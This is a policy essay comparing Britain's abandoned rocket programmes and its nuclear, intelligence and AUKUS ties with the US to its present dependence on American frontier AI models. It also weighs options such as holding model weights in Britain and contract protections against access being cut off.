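France built its own bombers, land-based missiles and submarines instead. Its first missile submarine went on patrol in early 1972, nearly four years after Britain's. At the peak in the late 1960s, nuclear weapons probably took up around half of French spending on military equipment. Hill writes that Britain has kept its deterrent going at "minimal expense" since the mid-1960s. France's higher spending gave it missiles it could maintain without relying on a foreign government, and rocket engineers who went on to build satellite launchers.

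### Black Arrow

Black Arrow was a much smaller project, a 13-metre rocket that could put about 100 kilograms into low orbit and reused technology from an earlier British test rocket. In 1964 officials put its development cost at about £10 million, roughly a fiftieth of the cost of finishing Blue Streak. The Treasury still opposed it. In a 1965 letter that Hill reproduces, a Treasury official asked, "why should we in fact wish to give UK scientists and technicians this experience?"

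Black Arrow's first test flight failed in 1969 and its second succeeded in March 1970. A launch in September 1970 was meant to put a satellite into orbit, but the second-stage engine lost thrust 13 seconds too early, the minister Frederick Corfield told MPs (Hansard, 1970). The government then asked William Penney, who had led the British atomic bomb project, to review the programme.

Penney found that Britain was building about one Black Arrow a year. That was too few to prove the rocket reliable, but more than the country needed, since its next two major satellites were three years apart. Slower production would have been inefficient, and there was no money for more satellites. He concluded that "the nation would have much to gain and little to lose" from switching to American launchers. But he advised ministers to formally approach the Americans first, and to end the programme only once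 they were sure of acceptable terms. He also wanted a spare Black Arrow ready in case the next launch failed.

Edward Heath, the prime minister, had worried that cancelling Black Arrow might harm scientific co-operation with Europe, because France was developing its own launcher. By July 1971 France had deferred that programme and was itself using the American Scout rocket. Heath and his colleagues agreed to cancel Black Arrow and asked for the announcement to come as late as possible.

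Corfield announced the decision on 29 July 1971, in a written answer that attracted little attention. He allowed one last launch, and the people who had built the rocket were already losing their jobs when Black Arrow put the Prospero satellite into orbit from Woomera, Australia, on 28 October. Britain became the sixth country to launch its own spacecraft, according to Science Museum Group's *Black Arrow R4 1971*.

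The next satellite in the series, Miranda, was launched on a Scout rocket in 1974, as Corfield had promised. The Black Arrow meant to carry it went to the Science Museum in London.

### Did NASA withdraw an offer of free launches?

According to a popular story, NASA offered to launch British satellites for free, then withdrew the offer once Britain had cancelled Black Arrow. Hill writes that the offer "evaporated", but gives no source for its withdrawal.

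The United States probably did make some such offer. Watkinson mentioned an American offer to launch British satellites "under their terms" in 1960, and Hill reports that some defence officials later wanted to use free American launches instead of Black Arrow. The story may also come from NASA's free launch of Britain's first satellite, Ariel 1, in 1962 as a joint scientific project.

However, ministers do not seem to have cancelled Black Arrow because they expected free launches. Penney had already recommended that Britain buy American rockets. On the day Corfield announced the cancellation, he told Parliament that the Scout for the next satellite was "to be purchased from N.A.S.A." (Hansard, 1971).

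Other accounts describe different offers. According to the University of Alabama in Huntsville's *Black Arrow*, NASA and Britain were close to a deal to carry satellites on each other's rockets, but it fell through because of the cancellation. According to Wight Aviation Museum's *Black Arrow History*, the Americans offered Scout at a reduced price. NASA could have made several offers over the years, but nothing in these accounts shows that it lured Britain into giving up its rocket and then broke its promise.

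### The later price of having no launcher

Hill argues that the rockets Britain abandoned could have made money in the 1980s and 1990s, when the market for launching communications satellites grew. This is implausible for Black Arrow, which was far too small to put a useful satellite into the high orbit that most communications satellites used at the time. The proposed improvements would only have roughly doubled the load it could carry.

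Britain's bigger missed opportunity was probably the European launcher. By 1968 Britain had refused to make new financial commitments to the organisation developing the Europa rocket, and a Conservative MP complained in Parliament that France was already ahead of Britain in space technology (Hansard, 1968). Europa never put a satellite into orbit. France then led development of its successor, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and became one of the world's main commercial launchers. Britain might have had a larger share of that business if it had kept paying, but it would first have paid for years of failures.

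Britain could still build satellites without its own launcher, and it has a successful satellite industry today. It mainly lost its independence and the option to return to building rockets. A later government could legally have restarted the programme, but contractors demolished the launch facilities at Woomera within a year of the last flight. By 2012 Hill thought there was no prospect of reviving British rocketry, because the experienced engineers had retired and the infrastructure had gone.

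### How far does this apply to AI?

The cost of Blue Streak is a weak guide to whether Britain would give up frontier AI. Spread over five or six years, the £500 million to £600 million for the missile would have taken about 6% of a defence budget of roughly £1.6 billion a year. A British frontier laboratory, at the £2.1 billion a year estimated earlier, would take less than 3% of planned defence spending, although its costs would keep rising with each new model. Ministers dropped Blue Streak partly because their advisers thought it would be useless even when finished, and nobody has made that case against a frontier model.

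The larger difference is that Britain had physical possession of its Polaris missiles. Once they were on British submarines with British warheads, the United States could not switch them off, so British crews could act on the "supreme national interests" exception. If a contract for a hosted AI model had the same exception, the supplier could still have changed the model or shut off access by the time Britain invoked it.

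An AI agreement as good as the Polaris one would put the model's weights on computers in Britain and let British engineers modify the model. It would also cover replacement chips and enough technical documentation to keep the system working. Suppliers would probably resist handing over the weights.

Holding the weights wouldn't solve the problem permanently. Polaris needed American spare parts, and in the 1970s Britain spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, an upgrade to get its warheads past Moscow's missile defences. Weights don't wear out, but models become outdated much faster than missiles, which matters most in cyber defence. The agreement would therefore have to cover future models, as the Polaris agreement covered later improvements and eventually Trident.

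Britain also contributed an essential part of the weapon in 1963, but it currently makes nothing comparable for frontier AI. Kennedy could commit the US government to supply Polaris, but private companies own the leading AI models, so a treaty would have to stop both the US government and the companies from withdrawing the models.

Skybolt is a better comparison for hosted AI than Polaris. Britain gave up its own missile for one the Americans had not finished, and they then cancelled it for reasons that had little to do with Britain. OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK was a similar, smaller disappointment. Penney advised settling the terms before stopping. Britain has no frontier AI programme to keep running while it negotiates, but it could still apply his advice by getting a signed agreement on access before it promises not to start one.

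Britain might also find it easier to return to frontier AI than to rockets. The rocket engineers depended almost entirely on government orders, so their teams broke up when the orders stopped. London's AI researchers have many private employers and could keep their skills up to date even if the government never paid for a frontier model, as long as Britain's promise still allowed them to work on frontier models built by others.

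## How does privileged access to American technology work in practice?

The Polaris sale is one of several arrangements that give Britain American secrets and equipment on better terms than most allies get. The most useful precedents for AI are the nuclear weapons partnership, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and AUKUS Pillar II, a programme for sharing military technology with the United States and Australia. None of them rewards Britain for giving up a technology.

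### How Britain lost access to the bomb

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in showing that an atomic bomb was feasible, but the American project soon outgrew theirs. In August 1943 Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which merged the two efforts. Each country agreed not to use the bomb, or share information about it with others, without the other's consent. Britain let the American president decide what commercial benefit it would get after the war. In 1944 the two leaders signed a note promising full co-operation until both sides agreed to end it.

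Congress had not seen these secret understandings between the two leaders. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the 1944 note. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. It gave the US government ownership of the country's fissile material and barred officials from sharing weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain, whose scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos. McMahon later said he would have acted differently if he had known about the wartime agreement.

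Ministers decided in January 1947 to build a British atomic bomb. A year later Britain gave up its veto over American use of atomic weapons in return for a limited exchange of information, but gained little from it. Talks on a fuller partnership collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had worked at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested its own bomb off Western Australia in October 1952.

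### Why did access return?

Congress amended the McMahon Act in July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The amended law let the president share weapon designs only with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons itself. Congress had Britain in mind, since no other ally qualified. This wording is the best evidence for the popular British argument that Britain regained access to American nuclear technology because it had built the bomb alone.

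The dates fit that argument less well. The 1952 test did not reopen the exchange, and a 1954 revision of the law allowed allies only the limited data they needed for defence planning. Britain's first attempts at a hydrogen bomb, in May and June 1957, fell well short of the megaton its designers wanted. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which suggested that Soviet rockets could soon reach American cities. Later that month President Eisenhower met Harold Macmillan in Washington and promised to ask Congress to change the law. Britain's first successful megaton test came on 8 November, about two weeks after that promise.

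Military bases probably mattered less. American bombers had used British airfields since 1948 without the United States relaxing the ban, although Macmillan's agreement in March 1957 to host 60 American Thor missiles gave Washington another reason to maintain close ties with Britain. Diplomacy also helped, as Eisenhower and Macmillan had worked together during the war and both wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, when American pressure forced Britain to abandon its invasion of Egypt.

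Sputnik and the friendship between the two leaders best explain why access returned when it did. Britain's weapons programme explains why the access went to Britain and why the exchange was so deep. At the first technical meetings in 1958, American scientists saw British warhead designs and concluded that they had something to learn from them. France tested a bomb in 1960 but got no comparable agreement, so having the weapon wasn't enough.

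The United States can share warhead designs with Britain only because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises Britain as one of five nuclear states. Article I of the treaty bars nuclear states from helping a non-nuclear state to make nuclear weapons, so Britain would lose this help if it gave up its weapons. If an AI treaty copied this rule, Britain would lose its privileged access when it renounced frontier AI, unless the treaty made an explicit exception.

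### The Mutual Defence Agreement today

The two governments exchange classified information on warheads and submarine reactors under the agreement, and since 1959 they have also transferred nuclear materials and weapon parts. Britain bought an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine and tested its weapons under the Nevada desert from 1962 to 1991. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium to the United States and received in return about 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a gas that boosts a warhead's power. Scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories still meet in joint working groups.

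Either government can refuse a particular request, because the treaty covers only the information that both agree is necessary. The 1958 text also let either side end the information exchange after ten years, or at five-year intervals after that, with a year's notice.

Transfers of materials and equipment used to have an expiry date, most recently 31 December 2024, which the two governments had to keep extending. An amendment signed in July 2024 removed it, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The amendment also set out how Britain could pass submarine reactor technology to the United States, so that the exchange ran in both directions, according to UK Defence Journal's *Britain proposes removing expiry date from UK US nuke pact* (2024). Malcolm Chalmers of the Royal United Services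 Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, welcomed the end of the deadline in RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024), because a future American administration could no longer use renewal as leverage.

Twenty-seven MPs signed a motion arguing that a permanent nuclear cooperation agreement broke both countries' promises under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to UK Parliament records. The amendment did not need a vote in Parliament and would take effect in Britain unless either House objected by 23 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

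An AI agreement with no end date would be worth asking for, though Washington could still turn down individual requests.

### Five Eyes

British and American codebreakers began exchanging secrets at Bletchley Park in early 1941, before the United States entered the war. In March 1946 the two countries signed what became known as the UKUSA agreement on signals intelligence, the interception and analysis of communications. Five months later, the McMahon Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain. One reason for the difference was that the intelligence agencies could make their agreement quietly, without a new law.

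Under the UKUSA agreement, Britain and the United States would share their intercepted messages, codebreaking methods and results, and could hold something back only as an agreed exception. Neither would give the material to another country without the other's consent. Canada joined in the late 1940s, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956. The agreement is not a treaty, neither legislature approved it, and the governments kept the text secret until 2010. It depends on the agencies' continued willingness to honour it and on each country's own surveillance laws.

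The members divide up the world to avoid collecting the same material. They don't publish the division, but by most accounts Britain's signals agency, GCHQ, has concentrated on Europe, western Russia, the Middle East and Africa. Britain's most valuable contribution is its geography. The station at Bude in Cornwall is close to where transatlantic cables come ashore, and the British bases on Cyprus are well placed to listen to the Middle East. Britain also provides the land for Menwith Hill in Yorkshire, which serves the American National Security Agency (NSA). Britain has skilled people as well. GCHQ mathematicians worked out public-key encryption, which now protects online payments, several years before American academics published the idea. According to documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, the NSA paid GCHQ at least £100 million over three years.

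Political quarrels have interrupted the exchange. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had American agencies cut back what they gave Britain during a dispute over its dealings with its European partners, but the exchange soon resumed.

The best-known recent restriction came from Britain, which has territories in the Caribbean and had often helped the United States find smugglers there. In September 2025 the United States began attacking boats in the region that it said carried drugs, and by 21 November it had killed 83 people there and in the eastern Pacific. CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on smugglers because it thought the attacks broke international law, according to WBUR's *What the U.S. loses when our allies stop sharing intelligence* (2025). The British government did not confirm this. The Atlantic Council's *By alienating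 its intelligence partners, the US risks losing more than trust* (2026) says only that Britain, Canada and Colombia "may have stopped or adjusted" their sharing on the boats.

Trust may have fallen further in 2026. In April the Czech news site Britské listy relayed reports from The i Paper and the Financial Times that Whitehall officials were asking Americans seconded to British departments to leave sensitive meetings (*Britští bezpečnostní představitelé začali kvůli Trumpovi skrývat zpravodajské informace před USA*, 2026). An unnamed intelligence source called this tit for tat. John Foreman, a former defence attaché in Moscow, thought intelligence sharing was too deep to limit easily. The reports rest largely on anonymous sources, and none describes a general suspension of Five Eyes. In August the five countries' interior and security ministers still gave AI and national security its own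 section in their *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026* (Home Office, 2026).

Washington has cut off other partners. In March 2025 it briefly suspended intelligence support to Ukraine, as the Atlantic Council notes. Ukraine depended on American intelligence far more than the United States depended on anything Ukraine could offer.

Britain could retaliate in a similar quarrel by withholding the intelligence GCHQ collects, which American analysts use, but a customer of a hosted AI model could withhold only its payments.

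### AUKUS Pillar II

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021. Pillar I will provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology in eight areas: undersea systems, quantum technology, AI, cyber, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare, innovation and information-sharing. The House of Commons Library's *AUKUS pillar 2* (2023) lists AI among the original areas.

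American law was an obstacle from the start, because the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require an American company to get a State Department licence before sending military equipment or technical data abroad. Congress created an exemption for Britain and Australia in a defence law passed in December 2023. The law required the president to grant it once he certified that a country's export controls were good enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (2026). The State Department approved both countries in August 2024, and the exemption took effect on 1 September.

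The AUKUS exemption covers trade between authorised users inside the three countries. According to the UK government's *AUKUS* guidance, British companies must apply to become authorised users and meet American compliance rules. Britain issued its own general licence for exports in the other direction. The State Department made further changes in a final rule in December 2025, and Congress dropped a requirement that officials notify it of large exempt sales.

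The State Department also keeps an Excluded Technology List of items that still need a licence. The list as first proposed included missile technology and some source code, according to *DDTC and BIS Ease Export Controls for Australia and the United Kingdom*. The department estimated that about 18% of licence requests for the UK and Australia would remain outside the exemption, according to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*. That share probably understates the effect, because officials are most likely to exclude the most important technology.

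The United States can also narrow an exemption after granting it. Canada has long had one, and in 1999 the State Department removed several kinds of item from it after unauthorised re-exports. The department widened the exemption again in 2001, once Canada had tightened its controls, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States Studies Centre's *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States* lists possible suspension among the political risks of the AUKUS arrangement.

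Pillar II has delivered little so far. In September 2025, the MP Fred Thomas told a committee hearing that industry's view of the reforms was "There may be an approved list, but we still cannot really do anything" (Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025)). That December, MPs heard about trials of underwater drones and remote control, but Air Marshal Tim Jones conceded, "We are not scaling these things yet" (UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery, say MPs*). Thomas also pointed out that some of the exercises used equipment the three countries had developed separately, which is a much lower standard than building it together.

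The House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) called progress "inadequate" and asked ministers to delay admitting any new members until the original three had results. The American government finished its own review of AUKUS in December 2025. It did not publish the findings at the time, but the three defence ministers promised to move "full steam ahead", according to Naval Today's *AUKUS goes full steam ahead as partners shift from review to delivery* (2025).

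In May 2026 the three AUKUS countries agreed on the first joint project, which will develop sensors and other payloads for underwater drones, with delivery from 2027 (Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* (2026)). Ministers also agreed to shorten the list of excluded technologies.

In September 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, announced a separate AI partnership with the United States alone, between a Ministry of Defence taskforce and the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The two bodies will work on military systems that both countries can use together, for example to protect sea lanes and airspace, according to Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026). The announcement did not promise Britain a frontier model.

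### What would an AI agreement contain?

A frontier AI agreement could combine parts of all these arrangements. The parts differ most in what Britain would keep if the other side withdrew.

| What Britain would get | Closest precedent | What would survive a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to new models on the supplier's servers | AUKUS licence exemption | Nothing, once the supplier closed the account |
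| Weights on British sites | Polaris missiles | A working model that gradually became outdated |
| Joint evaluation | Nuclear working groups | Test methods and past results |
| Staff exchange | GCHQ and the NSA | The knowledge of returning staff |

**Early access** would let British officials use and test a model before its public release. The agreement should follow the UKUSA intelligence agreement and make sharing the rule, with exceptions that both sides accept. If Washington could write the exceptions alone, as it does for AUKUS, it might exclude the models with the strongest cyber abilities, which Britain would most want for its own defence. The agreement would also need to set a minimum period of access before release. A week would help testers a little, but three months might give ministries time to fix the weaknesses the model finds.

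**Storing the weights on British sites** would protect Britain best but worry the supplier most. A model with five trillion one-byte weights would fit on a five-terabyte portable drive. Unlike a missile, it could be stolen without anyone noticing, because a thief would only need to copy it. Britain would therefore have to offer very good security, probably at a site that GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence already guards.

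One compromise would be for the supplier to encrypt the weights and require a key that it renewed every month. This would resemble the arrangement for Thor missiles, which British crews operated from 1959 to 1963 but could not launch without an American officer's agreement. It would protect the supplier, but it would also let the supplier turn the model off by refusing the key. Britain would be better off with an escrow arrangement, in which a trusted third party would hold the weights in Britain and release them if the supplier broke the agreement or went out of business. Software companies already make similar arrangements for their customers. The holder would have to be beyond the reach of an American court order, and Britain would need enough chips ready to run the model.

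**Joint evaluation** would mean standing teams from both governments testing the same models and sharing full results. This is the easiest part to agree, because AISI already has the staff and an American counterpart. **Staff exchange** would put British specialists inside American laboratories and testing bodies, and Americans inside AISI. Ordinary problems can slow this down, as they have in AUKUS, where the Defence Committee found that security clearances, tax and jobs for spouses were making it harder for staff to move between the three countries. The committee suggested a special visa.

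Britain would also have to accept American rules. It qualified for the AUKUS exemption by showing that its export controls were comparable to American ones. For AI, Washington would probably want Britain to match its restrictions on selling chips and models to China, and perhaps to screen staff with access to model weights by nationality. With such screening, British universities could lose some of their foreign researchers. Matching the restrictions on China would also make Britain less convincing as a neutral host for talks between Washington and Beijing.

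### Private companies own the models

The main obstacle is that the US government does not own the technology Britain would want it to share. The McMahon Act had put fissile material and weapons information under government control, so in 1958 Congress could allow nuclear cooperation with Britain to resume by changing one law. Intelligence sharing also takes place between state agencies, GCHQ and the NSA. Frontier models, however, belong to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have shareholders, other customers and security concerns of their own.

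AUKUS is the closest precedent because its exemption covers private companies, but it only permits them to export, so a company can still decline to sell. Likewise, if the United States promised not to block exports of AI models, OpenAI could still refuse to supply them. AUKUS has delivered the least of the arrangements described here, but its dependence on private firms may not be the cause, since it is also the youngest and had no agreed project for its first four years.

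The US government could instead buy what Britain needs and pass it on. Lockheed built the Polaris missiles, but the US government obtained them and supplied them to Britain under an agreement between the two governments. With AI, the US government could license a model's weights with the right to share them with named allies. A company that sells access through its own servers would demand a high price for those rights, or might refuse to sell them.

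Britain could sign contracts directly with the companies and ask Washington for a treaty promising not to interfere. This could happen faster, but it would work only if both agreements held. The treaty would not help if a company cancelled its contract, and the contract would probably excuse the company from supplying the model if Washington imposed an emergency export ban. Because the best model can change within weeks, Britain would also need contracts with several developers, and a treaty that named only one could be out of date before Parliament finished reviewing it.

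Private ownership of American AI gives Britain some protection against a hostile president. When Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, no American business lost much money. Today a ban on selling AI to Britain would cost American companies sales in one of their largest foreign markets, so they would have a reason to lobby against it. Private ownership gives Britain no protection, though, if a company decides not to offer its best model outside the United States.

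## How secure is Britain's access to American AI?

Britain gets most of its AI from American companies under ordinary commercial contracts, alongside unenforceable government agreements. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models and refused to exempt Britain. Access to the general-purpose model was restored within three weeks. In September Anthropic released its next model for cybersecurity and biology only to organisations in the United States.

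### What Britain relies on

British ministries and businesses mostly use American models hosted by the supplier or a cloud company. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that Anthropic's models power part of a government smartphone app and that Google Cloud has agreed to train civil servants for free. According to techUK, only one of the government's 12 key technology suppliers is based in Britain. The public AI supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge all use American chips.

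The government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December, none of which is legally binding. The OpenAI memorandum covers possible investment in data centres, uses of AI in justice, defence and education, and sharing more information with AISI about what new models can do. When a ministry buys AI services, it signs a binding contract, but the contract covers only that service at the agreed price and usually lets the supplier suspend it if the law requires.

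Under the October 2026 Budget, OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits and access for a new National AI Biosecurity Initiative, on top of £165 million of public money, techUK reports. Credits are prepaid use of a model on the supplier's own computers, so they are worth nothing if the supplier closes the account. The companies could also give less, because £200 million is a maximum. Biosecurity researchers will probably want models with relaxed safeguards in biology, which are the models companies restrict most tightly.

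### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The broadest agreement between the two governments is the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum they signed in September 2025 during Donald Trump's state visit. It covered nuclear energy, quantum technology, joint AI research, common AI standards, and the promotion of data centre and model exports. According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. The deal did not guarantee Britain access to any particular model.

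The US paused the tech cooperation deal after about three months. In December 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that work would resume only after "substantial progress" in trade talks, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* (2025). American officials were frustrated by British rules on food and industrial goods, which are unrelated to AI. By February 2026 the two sides were discussing nuclear power again and planning a fusion summit, but the AI and quantum parts were not moving, according to a Financial Times story relayed by the Russian agency RIA Novosti. Kirkwood still called the revival partial in late October, and by then OpenAI had paused Stargate UK, one of the best-known investments.

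Two further disputes stand in the way, one over Britain's online safety rules and the other over its Digital Services Tax, which takes 2% of the revenue that the largest search engines, social networks and online marketplaces earn from British users. Trump has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. Andy Burnham's government has said it is willing to discuss the tax. Washington has already held back AI cooperation to seek concessions on food standards, so it could do the same over this tax, or over something that matters more to Britain.

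### What American law can reach

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most American export controls. Its rules still apply to American products after they leave the United States, so a British company may need a licence to send a controlled item to a third country (a re-export) or to pass it to a new user within Britain (an in-country transfer). Showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". The bureau can require a licence for a product by publishing a general rule or by sending a letter to a single company. In August 2022 it used letters to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, six weeks before it published a general rule.

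In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to most of the world through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Britain was one of 18 partners whose companies could buy advanced chips without a national limit. Most other countries faced a cap of roughly 50,000 leading chips over several years, and China and other arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. The rule also controlled model weights for the first time, covering unpublished weights from training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Both Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra would exceed that threshold. The rule exempted most transfers of weights to companies based in the 18 partner countries.

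On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. No replacement with similar tiers appears to have taken effect. The older chip controls remain, but they require a licence for a sale to Britain only if the buyer's parent company is based in China or another restricted country. In practice Britain can buy the chips as freely as it could have under the tiers, but no written ranking puts it ahead of other customers.

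No general American rule appears to control the export of model weights to Britain or the use of American models there. The bureau traditionally treated remote use of a computer as a service, which fell outside its rules. The US government has since tightened its restrictions on Chinese organisations that rent chips abroad, and in June 2026 it showed that it could apply controls to any user of a hosted model with a single letter.

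American law also applies to the cloud companies. The Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, warned in January 2026 that American authorities can demand data that Amazon and Microsoft store in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*. American sanctions can affect ordinary services too. In 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the British prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court itself.

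### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not sort its customers by nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, though its older models kept working. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a specific frontier model.

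Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public a few days earlier with strong safeguards, while only about 50 organisations could use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. American officials believed that someone had found a jailbreak, a way of making Fable ignore the safeguards that stop it from finding weaknesses in software. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that NSA reviewers and Amazon executives had raised the concern. Anthropic called the problem minor, and more than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting the company.

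Relations between Anthropic and Washington were already bad before the June order. Investor.bg's *Anthropic спря достъпа до водещи АІ модели заради забрана за чуждестранна употреба* reports that the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over contract restrictions. A developer on better terms with the White House might not have received such an order, so the June episode may overstate the risk to Britain's access to other companies' models. However, the same article notes that the administration had previously signalled, including in an executive order, that it would not introduce licensing for AI models, and the June episode shows that the executive order was a weak assurance.

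Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had his officials spend the weekend asking the White House for a British exemption. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a single anonymous source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance", and Britain did not get one. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) points out that the order did little damage to British business because the model was only days old and hardly anyone depended on it yet. The same order six months after launch would have been far more disruptive.

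The Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to some organisations in late June. On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He did not promise that the department would never require a licence again.

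Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the episode somewhat encouraging, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*. Anthropic could not block only foreigners, so the order also hurt American customers. Martin is right about this order, but one aimed at a single country would be easier to carry out. AI companies already refuse service to some countries, mainly by checking customers' location and ownership. If Commerce had told Anthropic to stop serving customers in Britain, the company could probably have complied within hours without affecting American customers.

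### Government orders, company decisions and breakdowns

The June suspension was plainly a government decision, but when Anthropic first announced a Mythos model in April 2026, the company chose to offer it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. AISI was among those with access, although Anthropic could have left British bodies out of this first restricted release.

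Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for a limited number of vetted organisations, all in the United States, and gave no date for widening access, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not get to test it. The Financial Times reported that British officials worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month.

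Reports then emerged that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Anthropic may therefore have excluded Britain under government pressure or by its own choice. The difference matters to British ministers, who could offer a company better security or a larger contract but would have to lobby the White House over a government request. They did lobby, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test leading models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

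If Washington again insists on testing models first, Britain's wait would depend partly on the Commerce Department's very small testing centre. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and has no permanent leader. Its staff have been asked to report informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). A shortage of testers alone could delay Britain's access to a model.

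Technical failures are much more common than either kind of deliberate withdrawal, and much shorter. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world for most of a day, including those of the British tax authority and Lloyds Bank. Amazon had strong reasons to fix it quickly. Companies also retire old models, typically with a few months' notice, which can break software that a ministry has built around them.

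### Would American companies really stop selling to Britain?

American companies have a commercial reason to resist a ban on sales to Britain, and the events of June support this. Anthropic objected in public and immediately began working to restore access. The company was preparing to go public and did not want investors to think that Washington could remove its best product. Other technology companies backed it, and the US government retreated after 18 days. Selling American AI abroad is also official policy under an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025.

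The argument is convincing for general-purpose models, because the United States would gain very little from permanently banning their sale to Britain. It is less convincing for a cut-off of a few weeks, since the June order went ahead despite its cost to a leading American company. The British government takes short interruptions seriously. In August the Financial Times reported that ministers had ordered an urgent study of the economic and cybersecurity damage from losing new American models, and a government source said that even a few weeks without them would hurt the economy.

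The commercial argument is weakest for models with the strongest cyber abilities. Anthropic sells Mythos to so few organisations that it would lose little revenue by excluding British ones. The American government also has the clearest security reason to restrict such models. Yet these are the models Britain most needs for its defence.

Martin also warned that Washington could use access as leverage. It could do so without banning anything. A British minister negotiating over the Digital Services Tax might concede more because they remembered what happened in June, even if no American official mentioned AI.

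### What would protect Britain?

| Protection | Against an American government order | Against a company's decision | Against a technical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American suppliers | Only if the order names one company | Yes | Yes |
| American service hosted in Britain | No | No | Against faults abroad |
| Weights on British-controlled machines | Mostly, for the version Britain holds | Yes, for the version Britain holds | Yes, if the British site works |
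| Open-weight model | Yes, with weaker performance | Yes, with weaker performance | Yes, if it is already running |
| Contract terms | Very little | Notice and perhaps compensation | Perhaps compensation |

The first protection would have worked in June, because Google's and OpenAI's models were still available, as was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. National Law Review points out that the most exposed customers were those whose software switched automatically to the newest model. A ministry could therefore protect itself cheaply by testing a second model in advance and keeping the option to switch. But the White House request in September covered two companies. If an order covered the whole American industry, Britain would need a supplier outside the United States, such as the French developer Mistral.

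Hosting American models in Britain gives only partial protection. A data centre in London keeps working if a site in Virginia fails, and the data stays in the country. But an American company that holds the weights and runs the service must still obey American orders in London.

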